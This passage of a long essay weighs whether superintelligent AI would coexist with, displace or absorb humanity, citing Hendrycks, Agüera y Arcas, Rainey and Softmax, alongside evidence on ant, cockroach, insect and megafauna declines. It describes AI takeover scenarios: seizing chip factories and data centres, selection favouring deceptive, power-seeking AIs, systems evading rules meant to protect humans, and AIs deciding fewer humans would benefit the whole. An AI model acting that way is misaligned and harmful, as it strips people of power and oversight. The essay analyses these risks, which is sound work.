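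An AI would not have to kill people to make them harmless. If it took over the chip factories and data centres, the remaining humans might be no more able to threaten it than ants are to threaten us. The argument that an AI would act against potential rivals is therefore better support for humans losing power than for all of them dying. The argument for extinction depends more on the side effects of the machines' projects and their demand for land and energy, both of which would grow with the projects.

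### Competition among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI plans to acquire resources. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition among companies and armies will produce AIs that automate human roles, deceive people and gain power, because those are the ones that succeed.

Evolution by natural selection can occur among nonliving things if they meet three conditions, which *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks in the journal Philosophical Studies, credits to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals have to differ, they have to pass on their traits, and some traits have to help their bearers survive and multiply. AI models plainly differ. In the slides for *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) lists ways in which models pass on traits. Developers copy a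 model outright, adapt it, or reuse its design and data in the next one, and AIs may also learn by imitating each other. Users adopt some models more widely than others, which satisfies the last condition.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" AIs, meaning ones that expand their influence at the expense of humans, whatever their intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, perhaps without believing it has done anything wrong. Another AI might help engineers build more intelligent systems that people understand less well. A company that rejected either AI to protect its staff could lose business to a competitor that adopted it. Over many rounds, AIs that devoted no resources to humans would end up with more resources than AIs that looked after them. The ant comparison leaves out this competitive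 pressure. The replacement of horses by tractors is a closer comparison, since the farmers who bought tractors had nothing against horses.

Hendrycks's critics question whether selection would favour selfishness when intelligent planners do the selecting. Dog breeders, for example, have long bred animals to obey people and not bite them. In a passage reproduced in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they say it isn't clear that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AIs. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies.

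The disagreement is largely about who would decide which AIs to copy. While people decide, they can reject models that behave badly, but only if they notice the behaviour and object to it. People have often chosen technologies that were bad for them, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes competition that leads to the "survival of the most addictive". Domestication is a reasonable comparison for AI today, but it would be little reassurance once machines chose and built their own successors.

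### Is intelligence about dominating or maximising?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks that much of the fear of superintelligence rests on mistakes about what intelligence is. He argues this in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* that Antikythera has published online. He thinks AI doomsday scenarios deserve more worry than a giant asteroid, but far less than nuclear war or climate change.

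Agüera y Arcas traces many anxieties about AI to the dominance hierarchies of primates. He says a hierarchy lets aggressive animals of the same species avoid constant fights by agreeing on who would win, but makes little sense between species. A farmer spends a lifetime tending wheat, for example, and Agüera y Arcas thinks it is hard to say which of them is the boss, though people assume it is the farmer. He argues that AIs aren't apes competing for status, have no reason to steal our food or our romantic partners, and depend on people and human culture even more than we do.

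Like Goertzel's remark about playground games, this addresses the fear that robots will want to rule, but not the fear, illustrated by the dam, that they will displace us while pursuing something else. The wheat example can even support the case for displacement. Whichever of them is the boss, farmers and wheat have together replaced vast areas of North American prairie without any hostility towards it. The point about dependence is stronger, but dependence protects people only for as long as machines need them to run the mines, factories and power stations.

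Agüera y Arcas also denies that intelligence means maximising any single quantity. If it did, he says, the fear of extinction would be justified. His evidence is that people's preferences can be circular. He quotes a 1969 example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which a man sets out to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each seems worth the small extra cost. By the end the car costs $2,593, and he would rather have the simple one. This could not happen if a single number measured how much he liked each car and he always chose the car with the higher number.

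Agüera y Arcas replaces the maximiser with an ant crawling over a tent. The edges, where the canvas meets the ground, stand for ways to die, such as starving or overheating. The ant must avoid them but can otherwise wander more or less as it likes. Food is good until the ant is full. He argues that nothing in a living system can grow without limit. He also argues that intelligence comes from many different beings modelling one another, so an AI that turned everything into paperclips would destroy what intelligence depends on.

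Omohundro had already considered circular preferences in his Memphis talk. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles, and other people can exploit the mistake. He expects a machine that can rewrite itself to find such flaws and remove them. Bostrom is more cautious. He thinks an agent has little reason to remove every inconsistency if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. Agüera y Arcas may well be right, then, that a real superintelligence wouldn't be a consistent maximiser.

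But an agent doesn't need to be a maximiser to use up resources. Humans are his main example of beings without a single overriding goal, and he says in the same chapter that their activities have caused planetary "hyperthermia". They were pursuing warm houses, cheap travel and thousands of other things. A limit to growth helps only if it comes early enough. He expects the human population to peak this century, but farming already takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land.

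Soares makes a similar reply in a parable in the online supplement, which illustrates that an AI with many goals is no safer for people than an AI with one if none of those goals concerns people. An engineer says that the AI won't be monomaniacal. A colleague answers that humans would seem monomaniacal to a being that valued only titanium cubes, since they would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never spare one for cubes. The engineer then hopes that the AI's values will at least be complex. The values do turn out to be complex, but the AI burns the biosphere for fuel and fills the universe with intricate puppet shows that nobody watches.

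Agüera y Arcas's objection weakens the case for total extinction. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof keeps taking resources because it maximises a score, and the proof doesn't cover an agent that might take a lot and then turn to something else. An AI with many values is also more likely to have at least one that concerns humans, especially if it learned its values from human writing. But neither possibility would do much to stop machines from taking most of the land, which would be displacement even if some people survived.

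## The case that humans would become parts of a larger whole

In both coexistence and displacement, humans and machines remain two separate parties. Some biologists and AI researchers instead expect people and AI to rely on each other more and more, until they are like organs in one body and it no longer makes sense to ask what one would do to the other. Their best evidence is that separate living things have merged into larger ones several times in the history of life.

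### How separate organisms became one

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these events *major evolutionary transitions*. In the kind that matters here, units that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Agüera y Arcas, in the chapter that Antikythera published, lists three features that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry found in them:

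1. *Loss of separate reproduction.* The parts can reproduce only as parts of the whole. A cell in your skin can divide, but its descendants will die when you do.
2. *Division of labour.* The parts specialise, which makes the whole more efficient. Muscle cells contract and liver cells break down toxins, and neither could do the other's job.
3. *New carriers of information.* The whole has new ways of storing information and passing it on, which gives selection something new to act on. Language, for example, lets children inherit skills that no gene contains.

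In 1995 Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, from the first replicating molecules to human societies. The list includes the origins of complex cells, of animals and plants, and of insect colonies such as those of ants. Most worker ants never breed, and the colony produces daughter colonies through its queens and males. The ants in Hawking's warning about the anthill had therefore already become parts of a larger whole.

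The partners in a transition may be related or unrelated. All the cells of an animal descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, so a liver cell that dies working for the body still helps copies of its own genes. Unrelated partners lack this reason to cooperate, so something else has to make each one's success depend on the other's. Biologists call a merger of unrelated partners an "egalitarian" transition, though the partners may end up far from equal. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, uses the term in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He thinks humans will almost certainly never merge with one another as bees have, but he considers a merger between humans and AI quite feasible.

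### What the mitochondrion kept and lost

The complex cell, which Witkowski took as his model for humans and AI, came from the most important merger of unrelated organisms. An archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life, took in a bacterium that became the mitochondrion. In another article from the same year, Rainey (2023) calls this an indisputable fact, since the genes still inside mitochondria match those of living bacteria and the genes in the cell's nucleus show its descent from something like today's archaea.

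A free-living bacterium of that kind has thousands of genes. Mitochondria now keep about 37, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Endosymbiosis*. In humans, only 13 of those code for proteins. A mitochondrion needs more than a thousand different proteins to work, and genes in the nucleus code for the rest. Some of the bacterium's genes disappeared because the host already did the same job, and others moved into the nucleus, which now controls when the cell uses them. A mitochondrion can still divide, but only inside a cell and with proteins that the nucleus provides.

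In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) warns that humans could build AI, merge with it, and become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are in our cells. Such cells descend from a merger between an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply its power. A single human cell can contain hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, but they control almost nothing that they do. Rainey writes that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in command of the result.

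### The bacteria that stayed outside

Agüera y Arcas is more optimistic. He thinks AI may be the next in a series of major transitions that continued long after language. Farming bound people to crops and animals. The Industrial Revolution then joined people to heat engines, which released energy on a new scale, much as mitochondria had. He argues that until the 2020s machines handled only simple control tasks while people's brains did all the complicated modelling, but that complex artificial predictors will soon outnumber people.

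He also observes that the older forms usually survive. Complex cells didn't replace bacteria, sexual reproduction didn't replace asexual reproduction, and social insects didn't replace solitary ones. This resembles the reassurance that humans could survive alongside superintelligence as ants survive alongside humans, with bacteria in the ants' place.

However, the bacteria alive today descend from bacteria that never joined a complex cell and so kept their own genes and way of reproducing, whereas the bacterium that went inside lost both. The survival of bacteria is therefore encouraging for people who remain outside the new whole, but it is very little evidence about what would happen to people who become part of it.

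Most people already seem to be part of a larger whole, judging from Agüera y Arcas's examples. He contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who can walk into the jungle with no tools or clothes and come out three days later with baskets of food. A New Yorker, he says, can no more survive alone than a cell from your body can. He imagines a nuclear explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse destroys most electronics in the United States. It would cause mass death there but wouldn't affect the Pirahã. The Pirahã, who number only several hundred, are perhaps the people today who most resemble the bacteria that stayed outside.

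Staying outside the larger whole isn't always safe either. Agüera y Arcas says that the first three transitions on the list are speculative, while the other five are better supported because both the older and newer forms still exist. The older forms are therefore missing from three of the eight. For example, life may once have used RNA without DNA or proteins, but nobody has found a free-living organism that still does. If such organisms existed, their more capable descendants probably outcompeted them. The best-documented transitions are those whose older forms survived for biologists to study, so survival may look more common than it was.

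Complex cells also left bacteria plenty of places to live. People who stayed outside a human–AI whole would need the same kind of room, so their prospects would depend on whether the assumptions about land, energy and side effects in the case for coexistence are true.

### From dependence to a new individual

Agüera y Arcas's farmer and wheat depend on each other but don't form a new organism, so mutual dependence isn't enough for two partners to count as one individual.

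Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, addressed the question in *PNAS* in September 2025. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the opening of their article. Rainey and Hochberg describe a worldwide AI that has no offspring but advises people, mediates between them, learns from them and probably modifies its own code in response. As people and this system came to depend on each other, natural selection might begin to act on the two together. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes the possible result as an entity that AI coordinates, with humans as its subcomponents.

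*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes how humans and AI might divide the work. Humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the hub for information, like the nucleus of a cell. The release also lists early signs of integration. AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. People also rely on AI for memory and decisions, so they may find it hard to manage without it.

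Hochberg says in the release that such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. This is less comforting for the parts than for the whole, because a cell can be very stable even though the mitochondria inside it have lost their autonomy.

#### How selection could act on a pair

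An experiment that Rainey describes in his 2023 paper shows how selection can act on two unrelated things as one. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with two strains of the same bacterium, one that glows red and one that glows green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30.

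The experimenters ran two versions of the experiment, each for 35 rounds. When they chose communities at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every one. When they chose the yellowest communities, both strains survived. Neither strain had any tendency to cooperate with the other. The selection rule kept them together, because green cells that crowded out the red ones kept their own community from being chosen.

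Rainey calls an outside rule of this kind a scaffold. In computer models, partners that evolve under a scaffold can develop ties that outlast it. He suggests that for humans the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices. Selection would then act on each person and device as a single unit. He worries that a government or a religious group could use such a law to pass on algorithms that serve its own ends.

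Rainey thinks such a transition could happen soon, but it would probably be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take about 900 years. People also currently replace their AI models far more often than they have children, so a child born today is unlikely to grow up with the model their parents used. The child might inherit their parents' stored conversations and settings, but only if the new model still used them in much the same way.

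#### Three ways in

AI differs from the bacterium in the first complex cell because humans made it. In a 2026 paper about this difference, Rainey calls a transition *autogenic* when a lineage produces the new component itself instead of meeting it in the outside world. He thinks people could easily miss such a transition while it was happening, because the component would look like a mere tool. He describes three ways AI could enter human evolution.

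The first is AI that persists without reproducing. Companies retrain and update a system, and each version keeps what the last one learned. Rainey says today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such a system could change which people do well and have children, but people and language models don't reproduce together.

AI could also form its own lineages, in which systems copy themselves, vary and compete. Humans might then become partners with some of these lineages, as the archaeon did with the bacterium. Each side would still have its own interests, so the partnership would need a way to punish cheating or choose better partners.

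Finally, children could inherit AI from their parents, as in the law that Rainey imagined in 2023. A dependable rule that gave each child an AI shaped by the parents' use would be enough, without adding anything to human DNA. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because the human-AI pair would have its own line of descent.

A new individual would exist only if Lewontin's conditions for natural selection held for the combination of human and AI, and not only for its parts. The combination would need:

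- *Variation.* Combinations already differ, since people use different systems in different ways, and some of the differences probably affect their success.
- *Reproduction.* A combination has to produce new combinations. This doesn't happen today, because people have children and companies train models, but these are separate events.
- *Inheritance.* New combinations have to resemble the ones they came from. Only fragments of this exist. Parents hand down phones, apps and subscriptions, for instance, but no stable rule makes a child's AI resemble a parent's.

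So only variation is clearly present, and humans and AI are not yet close to being one individual. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's paper doesn't predict such a transition and only sets out how people could recognise one.

#### Companies that have offspring

The slowness of human generations may matter less if the new individual is a company. Rainey points out that companies vary and compete but don't normally reproduce. AI could make it possible for them to do so. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and way of making decisions in an AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new city and hire new people around it. The new firm would resemble the old one much as a child resembles a parent, and markets would favour the firms that left the most successful copies.

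Rainey credits part of this idea to Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt says it is still unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could come under this kind of selection.

This version could happen in years instead of centuries. But the people in it would be less secure than mitochondria, because a company can replace its staff, while a cell can't get new mitochondria from outside. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people to the extent that they comply with the AI's routines.

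#### One individual, two minds

A combination of people and AI that evolved as a unit might still not think as one. A beehive reproduces as a whole, but few people would say it has a single mind in the way a person does. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) separates the question of whether a combination evolves as a unit from the question of whether it thinks as one, and describes five levels at which people and AI could be integrated.

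At the lowest level, AI is a tool that people could stop using without changing how they think. At the second, it organises or retrieves information for them, which Shi says is common today. At the third, the person and the AI develop stable routines in which each responds to the other. At the fourth, they share records that affect what both do next. At the highest level, they would jointly maintain memories of events. The person's recollections would change the AI's record, which would in turn change what the person later remembered, and both would use the result to plan and make judgments.

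Shi marks this last level as "not established" and doesn't think frequent use is enough to reach it. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system remains an outside support.

### Organic alignment

Rainey describes a merger that could happen without anyone intending it. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, wants to create something like it deliberately. His start-up, Softmax, works on what he calls *organic alignment*, in which agents come to share goals as the cells of a body do, without anyone controlling them from above.

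Softmax's *Align to flourish* explains the idea with liver and muscle cells, which do very different things but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy. Emmett Shear thinks the same principles apply to ant colonies and human teams. In Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax*, he describes peers who find their roles in a greater whole while keeping their individual identities.

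He contrasts this with what he calls hierarchical alignment, in which a developer tries to make an AI obey a person or a set of rules. This approach works until the person or the rules are wrong, and a very clever subordinate is more likely to be right when its superior is wrong. In Softmax's view, control therefore works best on weak AI, even though stronger AI needs it more.

Softmax trains many software agents together in simple game-like worlds, using reinforcement learning, which rewards success. The first aim is for agents in small groups to align with each other. If that works, each group should behave as one larger agent. Softmax would then train those larger agents together, and repeat the process until the agents were capable enough to align with humans in the same way. A reply in the forum thread *Alignment first, intelligence later* that sets out Softmax's position argues that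 an AI can be safe only if it sees itself as part of human civilisation and, on reflection, wants that civilisation to flourish.

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. In an exchange with a critic on Twitter, he compared its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. In a coup, a subordinate seizes the top position and takes control of the whole system at once. Cancer starts when one part stops serving the body and multiplies. Every agent therefore has to keep realigning itself for as long as the whole exists, and an immune system has to deal with those that stop. Shear added that an AI that tries to grow without limit has already become cancerous.

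The comparison with an immune system may be less encouraging than he intends. Cancer causes about one in six human deaths, although animals have been evolving defences against it for hundreds of millions of years. The critic replied that an immune system gives a false sense of security if attacking is much easier than defending. A single superintelligent agent that turned against the rest might be very hard to contain.

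Tumours also usually die with the body they grow in, which limits the harm any one of them can do. Rainey's 2026 paper discusses some that don't. One kind passes from dog to dog, and its cells have outlived the dog they arose in by thousands of years. Similar cancers have spread among Tasmanian devils and shellfish. Likewise, an AI that could maintain its own power supply and factories would not need the civilisation that produced it.

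Another participant in the thread raises a different worry, that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the greater whole. A body can thrive while disposing of some of its parts. Tens of billions of cells in an adult human die every day, many by built-in self-destruction, and people have separate fingers because the cells between them died before birth. An AI could sincerely care about the health of the whole and conclude that the whole would be healthier with fewer humans.

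In its reply, Softmax calls for an agent that cares about the survival of both the whole and its parts. That would protect people if anyone could achieve it, but bodies are a poor model for it because they do little to preserve individual cells.

### Would the human part last?

Some people hope to remain part of the larger whole by connecting their brains to computers. In *After The Human*, Mark C. Taylor quotes Elon Musk's stated aim of creating "symbiosis with artificial intelligence" through his company Neuralink. Taylor, a professor of religion with type 1 diabetes, depends on an AI-controlled device that he wears on his belt. He argues that treatment inevitably turns into enhancement, and he expects what follows humans to be neither simply organic nor simply mechanical.

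Researchers have mostly tested brain implants as a way to help people with paralysis control a computer or speak, which is very far from thinking jointly with a machine. Better implants would carry more information between brain and computer, but they wouldn't make the brain faster. A neuron can fire at most several hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip change billions of times a second.

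This difference leads to the main objection to absorption, which is that competition would remove the slower biological part. Hendrycks's argument about companies that keep their staff while competitors automate applies here too. Once an AI's judgment is as good as a person's, a company that waits for a person to approve each decision loses time and money without making better decisions.

One critic doubts that humans would have anything to contribute to a machine economy. Machines already do most of the heavy physical work, AI would do the thinking faster, and chip factories don't need human bodies to produce more machines. The critic allows that cyborgs might exist for a while, but expects their biological parts to hold them back until selection eliminates them.

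Rainey's comparison with mitochondria assumes that humans would remain essential, but even mitochondria have not always remained essential to their hosts. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* descends from cells that had mitochondria but has lost them entirely. It gets its energy in another way, and genes acquired from bacteria perform the other function for which its ancestors needed mitochondria.

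The movement of genes into the nucleus may also have a parallel in the training of AI models on what people have written. Agüera y Arcas describes these models as compressed distillations of humanity's collective intelligence, which he sees as a reason to regard AI as human. But if human knowledge has moved into the part of the system that makes the decisions, the system depends less on the people who produced that knowledge.

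One reply from defenders of absorption is that mixed systems often beat uniform ones. Computers that run AI use specialised chips for the heavy calculation and ordinary processors for the rest, and engineers have little reason to replace this arrangement with a single kind of chip. This reply works as long as the slower part does something that the faster part does badly. Teams of humans and computers could beat the best chess computers for some years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the programs kept improving until a human partner added almost nothing.

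Another answer is that AIs might want to know how it feels to be a person or a squirrel, and merging with one could be easier than reproducing the feeling in silicon. Nobody knows whether an AI would want this, and one that did might need very few people.

Rainey's account of inheritance suggests a stronger reply. If human–AI combinations could reproduce only when humans had children, a combination that dropped its human would leave no descendants, so selection could never favour it. But companies can already copy an AI system without a human birth. Births would be necessary only if a law or some other rule required them, and systems that evaded the rule would spread faster than those that obeyed it.

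The most promising answer is that the strongest agents could agree to protect humans and punish any agent that didn't. A sceptic of absorption accepts that this could work but warns that the details would matter a great deal. If the rule were that every spaceship must carry 100,000 conscious humans, agents competing for power would spend as few resources as possible on keeping them. A defender proposes starting now, while people can still correct AI systems, by using those systems to help communities coordinate, and stopping if the next step looks unsafe. Humans would then rely on an agreement for protection, which could protect them just as well if they had never merged with AI.

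## What humans have done to ants, cockroaches and other animals

The argument from ants starts from the claim that humans became far more capable than ants without harming them. Biologists now have much better evidence about this than they did when Hawking wrote about the anthill. Ants are extremely numerous, but many kinds have declined since people arrived where they live, while a few have spread around the world with people.

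### Counting ants, and looking into their past

Schultheiss and colleagues (2022) produced the best count of the world's ants in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimating about 20 quadrillion, give or take 5 quadrillion, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. They gathered 489 studies that had sampled ants by standard methods, such as extracting every ant from a square metre of fallen leaves. They multiplied the average density of ants in each major type of habitat by that habitat's area, then added estimates for ants that live in trees or stay in the nest.

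Those ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals together but only a fifth as much as humanity. Schmidhuber's claim that ants weigh about as much as people therefore overstates their weight by a factor of five. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) puts the dry weight of all insects, mites and similar animals in the soil at about 200 million tonnes, with ants making up a tenth of it. Carbon is about half of an insect's dry weight, so those ants would contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon, which roughly matches the first estimate.

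The count has gaps, since few of the samples came from Africa or northern Asia and none from underground. Its main limitation for the comparison with superintelligence is that it covers only the present, so it does not show whether there were more or fewer ants before people took up farming.

Liu and colleagues (2025) looked further back in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*. They sequenced DNA from more than 4,100 museum specimens of 144 ant species collected in Fiji, according to Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026). A population's past size leaves traces in its members' DNA. In a small population, any two members tend to share a recent ancestor, so their DNA differs less than in a large one. A population that has grown recently has many new mutations that only a few members carry. Liu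 and colleagues used computer models to work out which populations had grown and which had shrunk.

Fiji has 88 ant species that live nowhere else. About 79 percent of them have declined since people first reached the islands some 3,000 years ago, and the decline sped up in the past 300 years. Beckwith points out in *Revealed*, a summary of the research, that those were the centuries of European contact, industrial farming and imported species. Ants that live all over the Pacific or that people brought with them have mostly become more common, especially in disturbed lowland areas. Among the species unique to Fiji, those most sensitive to habitat disturbance were the most likely to decline.

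The researchers can't pinpoint the exact cause, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*. But the timing and the link with disturbance both point to people. If people are responsible, they caused the decline without wishing to harm the ants, and without knowing about it until geneticists found it. This is much closer to Hawking's dam than to the reassuring version of the ant story.

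Mauritius may be further along the same path. Over about 400 years, people logged most of the island's forest. Nine ant species unique to Mauritius remain, all in mountaintop forest. *Invasions, DNA barcodes, and rapid biodiversity assessment using ants of Mauritius* suggests they could be the last of a much richer group, the rest of which disappeared with the lowland forest.

### Ants that travelled with people

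Some ants have benefited greatly from humans. Wong, Economo and Guénard found in *The global spread and invasion capacities of alien ants* that people have carried at least 520 species outside their native ranges, and that about 60 percent of those have established themselves in the wild. The Argentine ant comes from the Paraná River basin in South America. *Potential Distribution of Linepithema humile* says that trade probably spread it from the 1800s onwards, that the first confirmed invasion was in Madeira in 1882, and that it now lives in 36 countries on six continents. Its main colony in Europe stretches more than 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of Portugal, Spain and France, according to *Pathogen evasion of social immunity*.

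The red imported fire ant, from the same river basin, arrived in Mobile, Alabama, in 1933, probably in soil carried as ballast on a cargo ship. Wylie, Wills and colleagues (2026) report in *How hitchhiking by fire ants* that after the Second World War the ants spread across the South in turf and garden shrubs that Americans moved to build new suburbs. They now occupy over 140 million hectares in 15 states. A queen with 10 to 25 workers is enough to start a new colony, and inspectors in California have found fire ants in 86 different kinds of product.

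Fire ants also test the reassurance Kadidal drew from cockroaches, that a species can survive a much cleverer one that wants it gone. Australia has had nine fire ant invasions and eradicated eight, mostly small outbreaks at ports. The ninth, in Brisbane, covers about 830,000 hectares despite an eradication programme that began in 2001. People can wipe out an ant population if they catch it early and care enough, but they have failed against a large one that keeps moving in soil and hay. They failed because their detection methods and poisons are limited, and a superintelligence might not share those limits.

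These ants succeed partly at the expense of other ants. *Non-native ants are breaking down biogeographic boundaries and homogenizing community assemblages* (Aulus-Giacosa, Ollier and Bertelsmeier, 2024) compared the ants of 536 countries and regions before and after people moved species around. Only about 2 percent of the 13,774 species studied had settled somewhere new, but 52 percent of the pairs of regions had become more alike in their ants, and only 7 percent less alike. The effect was strongest on islands.

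It is therefore true that ants are still here, but some have done well and others badly. Whether humans should hope to be treated as ants have been depends on which ants are meant.

### About one cockroach species in a hundred

The cockroach most people have in mind is the German cockroach, which lives in buildings worldwide and has no known wild population. *Solving the 250-year-old mystery of the origin and global spread* (Tang, Vargo and colleagues, 2024) compared the DNA of 281 German cockroaches from 17 countries at about 158,000 points where it varied. It found that the species evolved from the Asian cockroach only about 2,100 years ago, probably by adapting to human settlements in India or Myanmar.

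The German cockroach spread west to the Middle East about 1,200 years ago, perhaps with the armies and merchants of the early Islamic empires, and east about 390 years ago with European colonial trade. It reached Europe about 270 years ago. Steamships then shortened its journeys, and plumbing and indoor heating let it live in countries that had been too cold for it.

The German cockroach would not exist without humans, so it is misleading to say that it survived their rise. It does survive people's attempts to kill it. *Status and Mechanism of Insecticide Resistance in German Cockroach* counts 102 studies of its resistance to insecticides, from 23 countries. Resistance spreads because a poison kills the insects it works on, and the rest breed within a few months.

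The German cockroach may be the most encouraging animal in this debate, since it lives on what a stronger species leaves lying around. But it can do so because it likes the same things people do, and finds warmth, water and food in their kitchens. A data centre is warm but has nothing for a human to eat, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would happen to build places where people could live.

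Household pests are also unrepresentative of cockroaches as a whole. Of the roughly 4,600 described species, *Arthropod-Microbiota Integration* counts 20 to 30 as pests, and *Cockroach Infestation in Bahir Dar Area of Ethiopia* says about 50 often live alongside people. By either count, around 99 percent of cockroach species live in forests, deserts, caves and other wild places, and most people will never see them.

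Some cockroach species are in trouble. The Lord Howe Island cockroach, which lives on a small group of islands off eastern Australia, is about four centimetres long, has no wings and eats rotting wood. People harmed it by accident when their ships brought rats. Sightings on the main island then fell steeply, and biologists came to think it had been extinct there since the 1930s. In 2022 a student found some under a single banyan tree (University of Sydney's *'Extinct' wood-eating cockroach rediscovered after 80 years*, 2022). People had eradicated the island's rodents three years earlier. *Island Syndrome in the Critically Endangered Lord Howe Island Cockroach Panesthia lata* reports that the surviving populations are highly inbred, which may make extinction more likely.

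### Are insects in general declining?

Reports of an "insect apocalypse" have circulated for about a decade. *Ecological dark matter* (Crocker, 2026) recounts that the weight of flying insects caught in one set of German traps fell by 76 percent over 27 years. The traps stood in protected areas, so setting land aside did not prevent the decline there. Crocker thinks the evidence for long-term decline is strong in North America and somewhat less consistent in temperate Europe, but most insects live in places that nobody monitors.

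However, *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects* used weather radar, which detects flying insects, and found no net change in their abundance across the United States. It also warns that the result depends on the starting year, because a large decline before the first radar records would be missed. *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century* (Neff, Bollmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take that warning seriously. If the worst losses elsewhere also came then, most monitoring began too late to record them.

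Studies also disagree because they measure different things. *Little long-term change in regional species richness of tropical butterflies* covers 166 years and found no steady fall in the number of species, but the mix of species changed. Butterflies that tolerate open country, or whose caterpillars eat many kinds of plant, increased, while forest butterflies and those found only in the region held steady or declined. A count of species would not show this change, just as the worldwide count of ants does not show what happened in Fiji.

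Being common doesn't guarantee safety either. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* cites research that found the steepest declines among the most abundant insects. The Rocky Mountain locust is an extreme case. In the 1870s its swarms contained trillions of insects and stripped farms across the western United States, but nobody has collected a live one since 1902. The leading explanation is that the whole species retreated between outbreaks to a few river valleys, where settlers happened to plough and irrigate the soil that held its eggs.

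Hawking's reservoir would fill only one valley, but for the locust a few valleys were enough.

### Large animals

Fifty thousand years ago the continents had about 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals heavier than 44 kilograms. By 10,000 years ago at least 97 of those genera were gone, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and a wombat relative the size of a rhinoceros. Scientists still disagree about how much of this was due to people and how much to the changing climate at the end of the ice age.

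The pattern of losses suggests that people played a large part in them. Australia lost nearly nine in ten of its genera of large animals after humans arrived but long before the ice age ended. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about one in five. The evidence is clearest on islands, because people reached many of them when the climate was fairly stable. New Zealand had nine species of moa, flightless birds the largest of which weighed over 200 kilograms. All nine disappeared within about two centuries of the first people's arrival.

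Small groups of hunters could do this because large animals breed slowly. Rats can replace a small loss in weeks, but an elephant is pregnant for 22 months and has a calf only every four or five years. If hunting made deaths outnumber births by just 1 percent of the herd each year, the herd would take about 70 years to halve, so a hunter might barely notice the change in a lifetime. After about 700 years, only one animal in a thousand would be left.

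### Great apes and other humans

The animals most like us have done badly too. There are seven species of great ape besides humans, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists two of them as endangered and the other five as critically endangered. Together they number well under a million, compared with more than eight billion people. People clear orangutans' forests and hunt them, and a female orangutan gives birth only about once every seven or eight years.

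Mountain gorillas are an exception. Their numbers have risen from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000, because guards and vets look after them and tourists pay to see them. That recovery is an achievement, but humans reduced to a thousand individuals in a few parks would have been displaced.

At least four other kinds of human lived within the past 100,000 years, and all are now extinct: Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans further east, and two small-bodied species on the islands of Flores and Luzon. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of our species spreading through Europe. They made tools, controlled fire and lived through several ice ages, so they were far closer to us in ability than any other animal alive today.

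Nobody knows why they died out. Their populations were small and inbred, the climate was unstable, and newcomers were hunting the same game. Violence may have played a part, but there is little direct evidence of it. There is no direct evidence that our species ever met the humans of Flores and Luzon.

Most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa get between 1 and 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, because Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. This is a sort of absorption, though it didn't produce the kind of larger whole that Rainey describes. People who hope to live on by merging with a superintelligence might not be satisfied if so little of them remained.

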